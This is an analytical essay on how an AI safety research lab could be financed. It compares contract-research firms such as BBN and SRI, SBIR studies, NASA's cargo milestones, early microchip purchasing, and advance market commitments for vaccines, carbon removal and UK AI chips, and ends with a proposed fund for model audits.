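| Total cost | 200 |
| Fee at 7% | 14 |
| Total bill | 214 |

Federal rules let a contractor count reasonable spending on its own research as overhead. In this example, the $6 million raises the overhead rate from 94% to 100% of direct costs, and customers pay the higher rate. With the $14 million fee, the firm has up to $20 million a year for research it chooses, enough to run Lab A. The firm can't raise the rate much further, because it would look expensive next to its competitors and some contracts cap the rate. Large defence contractors must also choose research that might interest the Pentagon.

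The firm can't direct the whole fee either. Some of it has to cover interest and lobbying, which the government does not reimburse. If customers pay two months after the work, they owe the firm about $36 million at any time, so growing by 10% would tie up another $3.6 million, a quarter of a year's fee.

The government can also ask for money back years later. According to SRI International's audited accounts for 2024, *Reports on Consolidated Financial Statements and Federal Award Programs*, Pentagon auditors had agreed the firm's final overhead rates only up to 2020.

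A new nonprofit without a negotiated overhead rate can charge federal grants a flat rate for overhead, which rose from 10% to 15% of most direct costs in October 2024. If Lab A's overhead were half its direct costs, it would have to cover 35 cents of overhead itself for every dollar it spent directly on a grant. It should negotiate its own rate before taking many grants.

### BBN's computers, contracts and products

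BBN began in 1948 as an acoustics consulting firm. In 1957 a new recruit, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, asked for a digital computer that cost about $30,000, more than BBN had ever spent on a piece of research equipment. Leo Beranek, then BBN's president, recalled in *A Culture of Innovation* (Walden and Nickerson, 2011) that he asked Licklider what he would do with the machine, and Licklider said he didn't know. BBN bought it anyway. In 1960 it leased a better one, priced at $150,000, and the two men went to Washington and soon won several research contracts that would use it.

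ARPA, as DARPA was then called, asked for proposals to build the ARPANET in August 1968. BBN learned the week before Christmas that it had won, in less than half the time DARPA took to make its SABER award. History of Computer Communications quotes Lawrence Roberts, who made the decision, as saying that the defence company Raytheon had an equally good proposal but BBN had a tighter team. The contract was worth $1 million, roughly $9 million in today's money. BBN shipped the first switching computer to the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969 and the second to SRI.

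The Good Science Project argues that BBN could carry out long engineering projects like this because it was a firm, and that such projects would have been a poor fit for a university laboratory. This seems relevant to safety work, since somebody has to build and maintain testing systems after the first paper is published.

BBN's speech research depended heavily on one agency's plans. BBN worked on ARPA's speech understanding programme from 1971 to 1976, and its modern speech recognition work began in 1984. Walden and Nickerson's book has a section headed "Scrambling for work" between its accounts of these two efforts.

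BBN repeatedly tried to turn its research into products. Its best investment was Telenet, a commercial network based on ARPANET technology. BBN first offered the idea to AT&T, which declined. It then put about $2 million into Telenet between 1973 and 1976, found outside investors, and bought more shares when Telenet went public. In 1979 the telephone company GTE bought Telenet and paid BBN $13.9 million in shares.

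BBN earned little beyond the dividends on those shares. In 1980 it made a profit of $2.8 million on revenue of about $47 million, and $1.3 million of that profit was dividends from GTE. Its own operations therefore earned about 3% of revenue, though this figure includes the costs of its newer ventures as well as its research contracts.

With more capital, BBN built a much bigger business in computers and private networks, and its revenue passed $300 million in 1988. But it bought a graphics company for $16 million in 1987, and six years later sold both that company and its own military simulation unit for a total of $13 million. BBN also raised $32.3 million from outside partners to build parallel computers, but stopped work on the next generation in 1991.

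GTE bought BBN itself in 1997. BBN became independent again in 2003, but in 2009 its owners sold it to Raytheon, which had competed with it for the ARPANET contract. Xconomy's *40 Years After Sparking the Internet, BBN's Long Search for a Home* (2009) suggests that BBN may have needed a rich parent to keep going, because it had produced few new commercial products. An investor called the sale an "excellent result". A safety lab with ordinary shareholders should expect them to judge a sale the same way, whatever its managers have promised about the mission.

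### SRI's robot, its university and its customers

SRI began as part of Stanford University. Between 1966 and 1972 its researchers used ARPA money to build Shakey, the first mobile robot that could reason about its own actions. They invented A\*, a method for finding the shortest route, to help Shakey get around a room, and programmers still use it in navigation and video games.

Students protested against SRI's military research in 1969. Stanford separated from the institute in 1970, and SRI continued the military work. SRI still owes Stanford money for the separation, in ten annual payments that began in 2025, each 0.4% of its revenue, less some exclusions. Based on its 2024 revenue, each payment would be at most about $1.75 million. If a safety lab inside a university took military contracts, it could also have to choose between that work and its place in the university.

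Siri, SRI's best-known AI product, also came from defence research. In 2003 SRI began leading a DARPA project to build a software assistant that would learn from its user. DARPA funded the research for years before there was a product to sell. SRI turned some of that work into a company, also called Siri, in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010.

The table shows where SRI's money came from in 2024. It counts spending under federal awards as revenue, which is approximately right because SRI bills the government for that spending.

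| Source | Million dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Defense Department | 152 |
| Health and Human Services | 48 |
| Education Department | 24 |
| Classified and unnamed clients, nearly all US government | 21 |
| National Science Foundation | 17 |
| Energy Department | 17 |
| Other federal agencies | 7 |
| Companies, foundations, other governments and everyone else | 118 |
| Royalties | 33 |
| Total, after rounding | 438 |

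Federal awards made up 66% of SRI's revenue. The true share is probably higher, because SRI's list of federal awards excludes other transaction agreements.

This money comes to SRI through many awards. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 362490* counts 327 federal programmes, averaging less than $0.9 million each. Losing any one would do little harm, but a government-wide ban like the one on Anthropic would hit most of them at once. SRI warns that big changes in federal research funding could affect it.

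SRI's revenue from projects fell $45 million short of its direct and indirect costs in 2023, and $38 million short in 2024. Some of those costs support licensing and other activities, so the research contracts alone did better than this. SRI lost $21 million in 2023. It made an operating profit of $2.5 million in 2024 only because its royalties rose from $4.5 million to $32.8 million.

In 2024, SRI spent $7.6 million, under 2% of its revenue, on research it chose itself. That would fund Lab A for about 20 weeks. The firm in the worked example has half SRI's revenue but could spend up to $20 million on such research, so the example is closer to the best case than to what a contract lab should expect.

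Buying machines would be even harder. SRI's bank let it invest at most $12 million in fixed assets over 12 months, which is what Lab B spends on computing in two weeks. SRI needed a waiver when it exceeded the limit.

SRI's largest federal award in 2024 came from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys military supplies and spare parts. Three contracts with the agency's Land and Maritime branch brought in about $28 million. In October 2025 SRI won another contract from the agency, worth up to $73.7 million over a little more than five years, for microcircuit emulation, which means making substitutes for chips no longer available. The government obligated nothing at the time of the award, according to EnvZone's *SRI International Secures $73.7M Contract for Advanced Microcircuit Emulation* (2025). This work is useful and fairly steady, but very different from SRI's earlier research on the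 robot Shakey.

### When the Pentagon changed its mind

In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a clear link to a specific military function. ARPA had been supporting computer scientists who followed their curiosity, but its managers now had to explain how each project would help the armed forces. Congress softened the wording a year later, but managers remained cautious.

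The amendment did not end military funding for AI. The programme tables of ARPA's computing office for fiscal year 1971 still listed "intelligent systems" and speech understanding, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*. ARPA's support for Shakey ended in 1972. The amendment may have contributed, but a slow robot that pushed blocks around a few rooms would have been hard to justify to military leaders even without it.

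Speech researchers lost their funding a few years later. Holloway's *The First AI Winter* reports that DARPA cancelled $3 million a year of speech grants to Carnegie Mellon University. That is nearly $20 million in today's money, about Lab A's entire budget. Holloway links the decision to a pessimistic 1973 British report on AI, but that link is doubtful because BBN's part in the same programme ran until 1976. DARPA had planned the programme to last five years and could decline to start another.

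How much these cuts harmed AI research as a whole is disputed. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* argues that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s. Particular labs could still have been seriously damaged, because a field can grow overall if one lab loses its grant and closes while two others expand. A funding plan for a single lab has to account for that risk.

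### Do repeated awards make firms worse?

BBN and SRI are famous partly because they did well. Research on the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) covers a larger group of firms. Under SBIR, big US research agencies set aside money for small companies. A company can win a small Phase 1 award to test an idea and then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to develop it. Qualcomm and the defence company Anduril used SBIR awards to grow, according to Schonander (2026). Other companies, which critics call "mills", stay in the programme for years, sometimes decades, and earn little outside it.

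Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared SBIR winners with similar firms over a decade. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but only in regions that already had a lot of it. Winning several awards did not improve a firm's performance. The agencies may have picked firms that would have grown faster anyway, so the awards may not explain the difference.

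Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, dealt with this problem by using the Energy Department's rankings of applicants. Firms ranked just above the cut-off for an award should be about as good as firms just below it, so if the winners then do much better, the award is probably the reason. Howell (2019) applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to two of the department's programmes with data from 1995 to 2013.

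Howell found in an earlier draft that a Phase 1 grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. On those figures, the department spent about $1.7 million, or 11 grants, for each extra venture-backed firm. The grants also increased patenting and revenue, and they helped most where firms were short of money.

The larger Phase 2 grants achieved much less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that their only measurable effect was a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2, and she found signs that stronger firms were less likely to apply. If so, the larger grants went disproportionately to firms with fewer alternatives.

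The most useful study for a safety lab compares two ways of choosing topics. The US Air Force traditionally told SBIR applicants exactly what it wanted. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* cites a request for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology that might help it.

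*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared winners and losers near the cut-off within each kind of competition. Open awards led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the firms' technology. Awards for specified topics had neither effect, but they made firms more likely to win further defence SBIR contracts.

Open competitions also attracted different firms, which could explain some of the difference. But in a 2021 version of the study, Howell and colleagues found that winning helped innovation even under the traditional system when the topic was less specific. That suggests freedom to choose the idea matters in itself.

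Venture capital and patents are poor measures of success for a lab that wants to avoid investors and publish its findings. The results on lock-in are more relevant, and they support broad calls such as the Alignment Project over contracts for a fixed set of tests. A lab's board could check every year how much of its contract income pays for questions its own researchers proposed. If that share keeps falling while revenue rises, the lab is probably turning into a mill.

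Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) argue that SBIR suits small-scale, well-defined but risky technologies with large benefits for people outside the firm. Much safety research is risky and benefits others. An evaluation of one kind of failure may also be small and well defined, but training a frontier model is a large project.

### What a safety lab could copy

Research contracts paid for excellent AI work at SRI and BBN for several decades. But BBN could start in computing with a $30,000 machine, about $350,000 in today's money. SRI's total revenue in 2024 would not cover Lab B's budget, and Lab C would need 46 times as much. The $14 million fee in the worked example would pay for 16 days of Lab B's computing.

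The fee has also become less secure now that the government prefers fixed-price contracts. Under one, the firm in the example would lose its whole fee if its costs ran 7% over plan, and researchers often misjudge their costs by more than that.

The harder problem is that BBN and SRI survived by changing what they did. BBN moved from acoustics to computers and then to networks, and SRI works on education, drugs and replacement chips as well as AI. This makes sense for a firm whose purpose is to do good research for whoever needs it. But a safety lab that followed its customers in the same way might survive for decades and no longer have anyone working on safety.

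To earn $14 million in fees, a lab would need $200 million of contracts, four times the published market for outside safety research. Even if it won every contract in that market, three quarters of its work would have to be on other subjects. Its managers would spend most of their time on that work and promote the people who were good at it.

A group of twenty safety researchers might do better to join an institute like SRI than to build one. They would get an accounting system, a negotiated overhead rate and colleagues with security clearances, all of which take years to acquire. But they would have to compete with the institute's other groups for its small independent research budget. They should settle their share of that budget, and their right to publish, before joining.

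## The government as first large customer

BBN and SRI mostly sold their researchers' time. A government can also finance a young firm by promising to buy what the firm will build. A buyer is an anchor customer if its early, large and dependable purchases let a supplier finance the capacity to serve it. NASA was an anchor customer for SpaceX's cargo flights, and NASA and the US Air Force were anchor customers for the first microchips.

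### How an order turns into cash

Suppose an agency orders $50 million of model testing a year for five years, and a lab can do the work for $30 million a year once it has the staff and machines. The order leaves a surplus of $20 million a year. At 10% interest, five years of that surplus are worth about $76 million today, so a lender who trusts the agency could advance much of that sum to get the lab started. If the agency can cancel after any year, a cautious lender will count only the first year's surplus, worth about $18 million. Investors who buy shares will make a similar calculation, though they may also hope for other customers.

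Milestone payments help a firm before its service exists. The agency divides the development work into stages and pays a fixed sum when the firm completes each one. The firm has to finance only the current stage and can use each payment to fund the next stage.

### NASA's cargo flights

In 2006 NASA needed a new way to supply the International Space Station, because it planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010. It set aside $500 million to help companies develop cargo craft that the companies would own. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014) is NASA's history of the programme. NASA used its own version of the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon later used to buy AI.

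SpaceX had fewer than 100 employees when it signed a $278 million agreement with NASA in August 2006. NASA paid the company for meeting milestones, which came about once a quarter and included design reviews, engine tests, demonstration flights and three rounds of private fundraising. Each payment reached SpaceX's account within three days of NASA approving the milestone. NASA also gave up its usual right to cancel at any time, which companies looking for investors valued. It could still withdraw if Congress withheld the money.

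In December 2008 NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for 12 delivery flights to the International Space Station. The company's Falcon 9 rocket first flew in June 2010, and its Dragon capsule first reached the station in May 2012, two and a half years behind schedule. NASA had expected delays and kept paying for completed milestones. It also added $118 million for further tests and improvements, so its contribution to development, which was meant to be fixed, grew by 42% to $396 million over 40 milestones. SpaceX contributed about $454 million, or 53% of the development total.

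The size of the savings depends on the comparison. Hackler puts the cost of developing and demonstrating Falcon 9 at about $400 million. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) first put the cost of a traditional programme at $3.98 billion, about ten times as much. After NASA staff visited SpaceX and corrected their data, the traditional estimate fell to $1.38 billion, and the same model predicted $443 million under a fixed-price approach.

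Even the revised gap is partly an accounting difference. The traditional estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and unexpected costs, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without them, the traditional estimate falls to $900 million, about twice the fixed-price one. Much of the remaining gap comes from the analysts' assumptions that the fixed-price project would have less oversight, steadier requirements and a more efficient team. The model's database also contained no commercial projects, according to a separate NASA presentation. SpaceX clearly built a cheap rocket, but these estimates cannot show how much of the saving came from the type of contract.

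### The company that couldn't raise its share

NASA's other partner in 2006 was Rocketplane Kistler, which had a half-built reusable rocket and a weak balance sheet. The rocket's original developer had filed for bankruptcy protection in 2003 with debts of over $600 million. NASA offered up to $207 million if the company raised about $500 million itself. By July 2007 Rocketplane Kistler had found only $300 million. NASA ended the agreement in October, having paid $32.1 million.

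The company said investors had refused because NASA would not promise to buy any flights. In April 2007 NASA had announced a $719 million extension of its contract with the Russian space agency, and that summer the station's managers indicated that they would commit to only three commercial flights. Credit was also starting to become harder to get. The company had an obvious reason to blame NASA, but Alan Lindenmoyer, who ran the programme for NASA, reached much the same conclusion. He wrote in 2010 that NASA should not expect companies to raise money from financial markets unless it was willing to commit to buying their services.

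SpaceX had raised money without a purchase commitment, but its founder, Elon Musk, was rich and knew other rich people. NASA replaced Rocketplane Kistler with Orbital Sciences, which already had the cash it needed. A safety lab without products is much more like Rocketplane Kistler than like either of those companies. Development payments that depend on matching investment are unlikely to help it unless somebody has also promised to buy the result.

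### Microchips for missiles and the Moon

Integrated circuits, or microchips, combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. They were at first too expensive for most civilian uses. In 1962 NASA announced that its prototype Apollo guidance computer would use chips from Fairchild, and the Air Force soon chose chips for its Minuteman II missile. According to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), these two decisions moved chips into large-scale production.

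| Year | All US chip sales ($ million) | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Sales to everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Apollo and Minuteman drove the chip market through 1964. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reports that Minuteman II's guidance contractor bought $16 million of chips in 1965. That was about a fifth of the year's sales. The Computer History Museum says Minuteman had by then overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer, so the two programmes together probably accounted for no more than two fifths of sales. These shares are approximate. Electronics World put military sales in 1964 at about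 65% of the total, well below the table's figure for the whole government, though NASA's purchases may explain some of the difference.

Chip prices fell fast. According to a post in the forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, Apollo's engineers paid $1,000 a chip in their first order, $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969. A forum post is weak evidence, but the fall after 1963 is plausible. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, cites an estimate that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time the industry's total output doubled. Between the end of 1963 and the end of 1968, the industry's cumulative sales rose from $20 million to $828 million. Because prices were falling, the number of chips rose even faster, so total output doubled more than five times. By that estimate, this was enough to cut costs by at least 70%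 to 85%.

Government orders gave manufacturers enough volume to reduce costs, and lower costs attracted civilian buyers. Texas Instruments itself paid for most of the research behind its first integrated circuit. Mowery argues that the prospect of large military orders worked much like a prize.

New firms also won purchasing contracts more easily than research contracts. In 1959 new semiconductor companies received only 22% of federal research contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales, and Mowery notes that they often won military purchasing contracts. A new safety lab without a record of winning grants might therefore do better selling to an agency than applying for research funding.

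### Would it work for AI?

Both programmes had a measurable service, a buyer with a lasting need, several suppliers and a private market that could develop later. AI safety work and access to frontier models each meet only some of these conditions.

An agency can easily check whether a cargo capsule reached the space station. It can check access to a frontier model almost as easily, by counting the queries answered and the hours the service was down. It could also order cyber tests of every new frontier model within three weeks of receiving it, but it would then be measuring whether the tests arrived on time, which is much easier than finding out whether they would catch a dangerous model.

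Governments will need to test models for as long as companies release more capable ones, but this need is easy to ignore. If NASA stops paying for cargo, the space station's crew eventually runs out of food, but an agency that cancels its safety tests may notice nothing for years. Demand for using the models is probably more secure, since civil servants use them every day. However, an agency can buy models from any of several companies, so no single lab can count on keeping it as a customer.

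NASA benefited from having two suppliers when one of them failed. Judging by the 18 bidders for the UK AI Security Institute's testing contract, there are enough suppliers of safety tests for governments to hire more than one. Agencies that buy frontier models also have plenty of choice, and they have used it to get Claude for $1 and ChatGPT at half price.

Frontier models already have a huge private market, so a government would not be their first large customer. But Lab B's research has almost no private market, so investors have little reason to share its cost with the government, as they did with SpaceX.

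Size is also a problem. NASA's $396 million, spread over six years, would fund Lab B for less than ten months. The $1.6 billion delivery contract would fund Lab B for a little over three years and Lab C for 29 days.

### A milestone contract for Lab B

Suppose a government agency agrees to fund Lab B's entire $500 million budget for one year, with a payment for each of five milestones. The lab spends about $42 million a month. The agency takes a month to check each result and pay for it, which is quick for a government judging research.

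| Due at the end of | Deliverable | Payment, a month later | Lab B's shortfall just before payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Research plan, security plan and reserved computing | $60 million | $83 million |
| March | A working computing cluster that an outside team has failed to break into | $90 million | $107 million |
| June | A trained model that reaches agreed scores on capability tests | $125 million | $142 million |
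| September | Methods that find 80% of the flaws another team has secretly planted in the model | $125 million | $142 million |
| December | Published tools, and an independent repeat of the main results | $100 million | $100 million |

Even if everything goes to plan, Lab B needs $142 million of its own or borrowed money to reach the end of the year. Larger early payments would reduce that sum, but, as with a grant, the agency would then lose more if the lab failed.

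The contract would work badly if, in September, Lab B's methods found only half of the planted flaws. That could be the most useful result of the year, because other developers may be relying on the same methods, but Lab B would lose $125 million for reporting it. Its managers would have good reason to negotiate an easier test in January or to avoid uncertain research altogether. Even success would be hard to interpret, since finding planted flaws doesn't prove that the methods can find flaws that arise on their own.

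The agency could instead pay regardless of the result, once the lab has properly run an agreed experiment and another team has repeated it. That would protect honest research, but the government would again be paying for effort, although with closer checks than most grants receive.

A delay would be almost as damaging. If the lab reached the September milestone six months late and kept its staff and computers, it would be $392 million short by the time the agency paid. The extra six months would cost $250 million, which the agency would never repay. SpaceX survived a delay five times as long, but it had investors and other customers.

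Lab B could not easily copy NASA's division of costs either. If it had to find 53% of its budget, as SpaceX did, it would need $265 million a year from donors, nearly nine times what FAR.AI's funders committed. NASA also had no authority to receive goods under its cargo development agreements and had to turn down extra radio units that SpaceX had built. An agency that wants Lab B's tools would have to use a contract or a prototype agreement instead.

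There is also no next customer when the year ends. NASA signed SpaceX's delivery contract more than three years before SpaceX finished its demonstrations. Lab B would need a similar order before it started, for example to supply research models and safety tests to several agencies. At $500 million a year, that order would be ten times the published size of the market for outside safety research.

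### When private customers arrive

NASA wanted its suppliers to find other customers and encouraged them to design their craft with those customers in mind. In a statement from about 2014, carried by SpaceRef, SpaceX said it had contracts for nearly 50 missions worth about $5 billion. NASA's original 12 cargo flights would account for about a quarter of those missions and a third of the money. The chip industry came to rely even less on government buyers, who bought only 10% of its integrated circuits by 1978, according to Mowery.

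These are success stories for space and electronics, but they are a worrying precedent for a lab that wants to avoid selling products. Investors covered more than half of SpaceX's development costs because they expected it to sell launches to many customers. If a safety lab raised money in the same way, its shareholders would want it to start selling AI once the government's order ended, so the anchor contract would only have delayed product sales by a few years.

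A permanent public need could keep the government as a customer. Federal chip purchases rose every year in the table even as the government's share fell. In 2014 NASA was still the only customer for cargo deliveries to low Earth orbit, although SpaceX sold launches on the same rocket to others. A lab could specialise in work that only governments need, such as testing models against classified information on weapons.

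Without a private market to attract investors, the lab would be more expensive for the government to start, because the government would have to pay the full development cost and then commit to buying the service for years. It might agree if it had no good alternative. By 2009 NASA regarded its commercial cargo suppliers as essential, and Congress gave them more money when they fell behind. The suppliers' final prices were also well above those in their original proposals, so a government has reason to be wary of depending on one lab.

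The arrangement looks most realistic for Lab A. A government would cover the lab's whole budget by ordering $20 million of testing a year for five years. The total of $100 million is about a quarter of what NASA paid SpaceX for development. It would be safer for the lab if two governments split the order.

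## Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment, a buyer publishes a specification and a price, and promises to pay any supplier whose product qualifies. A government that instead orders $20 million of tests a year from one lab has to choose that lab in advance, and may choose badly. Donors have used advance market commitments to buy vaccines for poor countries, and the UK government is trying one for AI chips. A safety lab could use such a commitment to build an auditing service, but not to fund research into aligning a frontier model, because nobody can yet write a specification for that.

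### Why the buyer has to promise first

Suppose a lab could spend $50 million on staff, secure computers and test methods, and could then audit frontier models for $1.2 million each. Only one government wants the audits. It wants 100 and values each at $2 million, so together they are worth $80 million more than they would cost to run. That is more than the $50 million needed to set up the lab, so the lab is worth building.

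But once the lab has spent the $50 million, it can't get the money back, and any price above $1.2 million is better than leaving its staff idle. If the two sides split the difference, they settle on $1.6 million. The lab then makes $40 million on the 100 audits and loses $10 million overall. A lab that expects this won't start, so the government gets no audits. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The government can solve it by binding itself, before the lab spends anything, to pay more than $1.7 million an audit.

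Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, turned this reasoning into a formal model. A donor buys a vaccine for a poor country from a single firm. Making one dose costs *c*, the capacity to make it costs *κ*, and the firm wins a share *β* of the gains when it bargains with the donor. *P*(*Q*) is what one more dose is worth to the donor when the firm's capacity is *Q*. A donor that owned the factory would expand it until

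*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*.

An independent firm pays all of *κ* but receives only a share *β* of what each dose is worth above its production cost. It therefore stops expanding when

*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*/*β*.

In the audit example, *c* is $1.2 million, *κ* is $0.5 million and *β* is a half. The lab would build capacity only for audits worth at least $2.2 million each. The government values them at $2 million, so the lab would build none.

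Under an advance market commitment, a donor puts a fund *F* in a locked account and pays a firm a top-up *s* on each dose it sells until the money runs out. Ignoring interest, the fund covers *F*/*s* doses. The firm receives the ordinary price *p* plus *s* on each of those doses, and only *p* on later ones. In return, it agrees to keep *p* low after the fund is empty.

This simple design can persuade a firm to develop a product, since a firm without a product gets nothing. But Kremer and colleagues found that it gives a monopolist no reason to build a bigger factory. The monopolist collects the whole fund either way, and a bigger factory only means collecting it sooner. If the fund earns interest, the monopolist loses nothing by waiting.

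The donor can fix this by setting a target supply, *q̂*, and letting a firm that supplies *q* draw at most *q*/*q̂* of the fund. A firm that supplies half the target then gets half the money, however long it waits. With an interest rate *r*, it now expands until

*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*/*β* − *rF*/*q̂*.

The last term is the reward for each extra unit of capacity. Donors used a version of this rule in their first large commitment.

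### Vaccines for poor countries

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The vaccine alliance Gavi launched the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the scheme, report how it worked in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

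Firms competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised 30 million a year secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as a top-up on its early sales. GSK and Pfizer each made that promise in 2010. At the maximum price, 300 million doses over ten years would earn the firm another $1.05 billion. The top-up would supply about 18% of the firm's income from the contract, but it would arrive early, when the firm had just paid for its factory.

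By 2018 the vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Gavi's price had fallen to $2.90, while the US government was paying $137. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

The effect of the commitment itself is less clear. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* (Pinsent, 2024) summarises an essay that credits it with speeding up both development and distribution by about five years. But vaccines for the strains found in poor countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. The five-year figure seems to come from a comparison that covers only distribution. Gavi bought rotavirus vaccines over a similar period without an advance commitment, and poor countries caught up with the global vaccination rate almost five years faster for pneumococcus than for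 rotavirus. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus one, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence, and Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Still, shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were also worse, which suggests that the fund led manufacturers to build more capacity. There is much less reason to think it led to the vaccines' development. This matters for AI safety because few of the products a donor would want are as close to completion as a vaccine in late-stage trials.

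Activists complained that $3.50 was well above the cost of production. Both firms stayed when the price dropped to $2.90, so at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start. The economists argue that a refusal would have done far more harm than the overpayment. By their estimate, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if there was only a 4% chance that the firms would refuse the lower price. A government buying audits would find this calculation much harder, because it can't estimate how much harm an audit prevents.

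### Covid vaccines and carbon removal

An advance purchase agreement is similar, but the buyer names the supplier and the quantity before the product is ready. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine, on condition that regulators licensed or authorised it. That suited a company rich enough to pay for its own trials and factories. Some other Covid agreements included push funding, with governments paying manufacturers part of the money before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. A safety lab with three months of cash would need an agreement that included such early payments.

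Carbon removal is closer to AI safety in that hardly anyone buys it for their own benefit. Frontier, a group of corporate buyers that the payments company Stripe launched in 2022, pledged $925 million for technologies that permanently remove carbon dioxide from the air. Until then the world had spent only $30 million on them in total, according to Pinsent. The pledge is for future purchases, so it does not show how much carbon suppliers have removed or how much they have earned.

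Frontier's money is meant to last until 2030, by which time it hopes governments will have created a permanent market. If they haven't, suppliers could lose their main customer just as their machines start to work well. A lab that built an auditing service around a fixed fund would run the same risk. It would also lack an agreed unit to sell, whereas buyers of carbon removal can agree to pay by the tonne because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whoever removes it.

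### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

In November 2025 the UK government (2025) promised to be a "first customer" for British AI hardware companies by spending up to £100 million on their chips, subject to due diligence and a performance condition. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million in June. The chips will be used for inference (running trained models) in a £750 million public supercomputer. According to Raconteur, the plan does not require the chips to come from UK-based companies.

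DSIT planned to choose a supplier in the summer of 2026 and have the first chips working in early 2028. Its *Expression of Interest* (2026), updated on 29 July, still described the commitment as "upcoming". By the start of December, DSIT had apparently not announced a supplier.

Until DSIT signs a contract, the promise works like a contract ceiling. A chip designer can show its investors evidence of a buyer's interest, but not an order.

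Chip designers can manage with a vague promise because they expect to have other customers, whereas a safety lab has no such private market to fall back on. Fractile, one of the firms featured in the Hardware Plan, raised more than £500 million in November from private investors, the state-owned British Business Bank and the government's AI venture fund, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. That round was over three times the size of the whole commitment.

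A related £180 million UK programme may be easier for a small lab to enter. The government acts as an early customer for start-ups that develop AI for particular public needs, and the firms keep their intellectual property. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two winners on 2 December. One will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and the other will try to cut the government's computing costs. Neither project is safety research, but a ministry could use the same programme to ask for a way to monitor its AI agents.

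### What a donor could order for AI safety

In June 2024, a commenter under Pinsent's summary wrote that a group was considering an advance commitment for AI safety credits, and asked for collaborators. The idea does not seem to have attracted any funding.

Verification hardware is probably the best candidate for an advance market commitment. It would let inspectors confirm what the chips in a data centre are doing, for example whether they are training a new model or only running an old one. A treaty between rival governments might depend on it. The buyer could specify how often the device must detect a hidden training run, how many false alarms it may raise and how much it may slow the chips down, then pay a team to try to fool it. Governments would be almost the only customers, so a manufacturer would have good reason to fear hold-up, where buyers force the price down after it has invested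 in development.

The money would go mainly to hardware companies, though. A safety lab might design the device or work on the hostile team under a contract of ordinary size. The UK's Hardware Plan includes £18 million in push funding for hardware security research, concentrated on flaws such as those in a chip's memory.

Software for testing models is harder to specify, because a tool that works on this year's models may be useless on next year's. Audits are easier to specify than software, since the auditor can update its methods and still deliver the same service.

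### Five hundred audits for $1 billion

Suppose several governments put $1 billion in a locked account and promise $2 million for each qualifying audit of a frontier model, up to 500 audits. The same money would fund Lab B for two years or Lab C for 18 days. Paid out per audit, it could support five labs like the one in the earlier example, each doing 20 audits a year for five years.

The specification should describe the auditor's work without requiring a particular verdict. It might require access to the model before release, with and without its safeguards; a minimum number of days spent trying to make it deceive its users or help an attacker; and a published report detailed enough for another team to repeat the main tests. The auditor must earn the same $2 million whether the model does well or badly.

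Even so, the fund would be paying mostly for effort, because an auditor could follow every step and still miss a serious flaw. Planting flaws for auditors to find, as in Lab B's milestone contract, would only partly check their work.

A judge has to decide which audits qualify, and most of the people who could do this well work for the labs that want the money, for the developers, or for government institutes that hire both. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms will lobby for a specification that fits their own product and excludes their rivals' products. An evaluation group that had spent two years on tests for deception would sincerely believe that every audit should include them. The UK's planned Centre for AI Measurement might be suited to writing the specification, since DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) gives it the job of helping to create new testing tools faster. If the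 judge also paid another team to repeat one audit in ten, at $1.2 million per repeat, the checks would cost about $60 million and the fund would cover 470 audits instead of 500.

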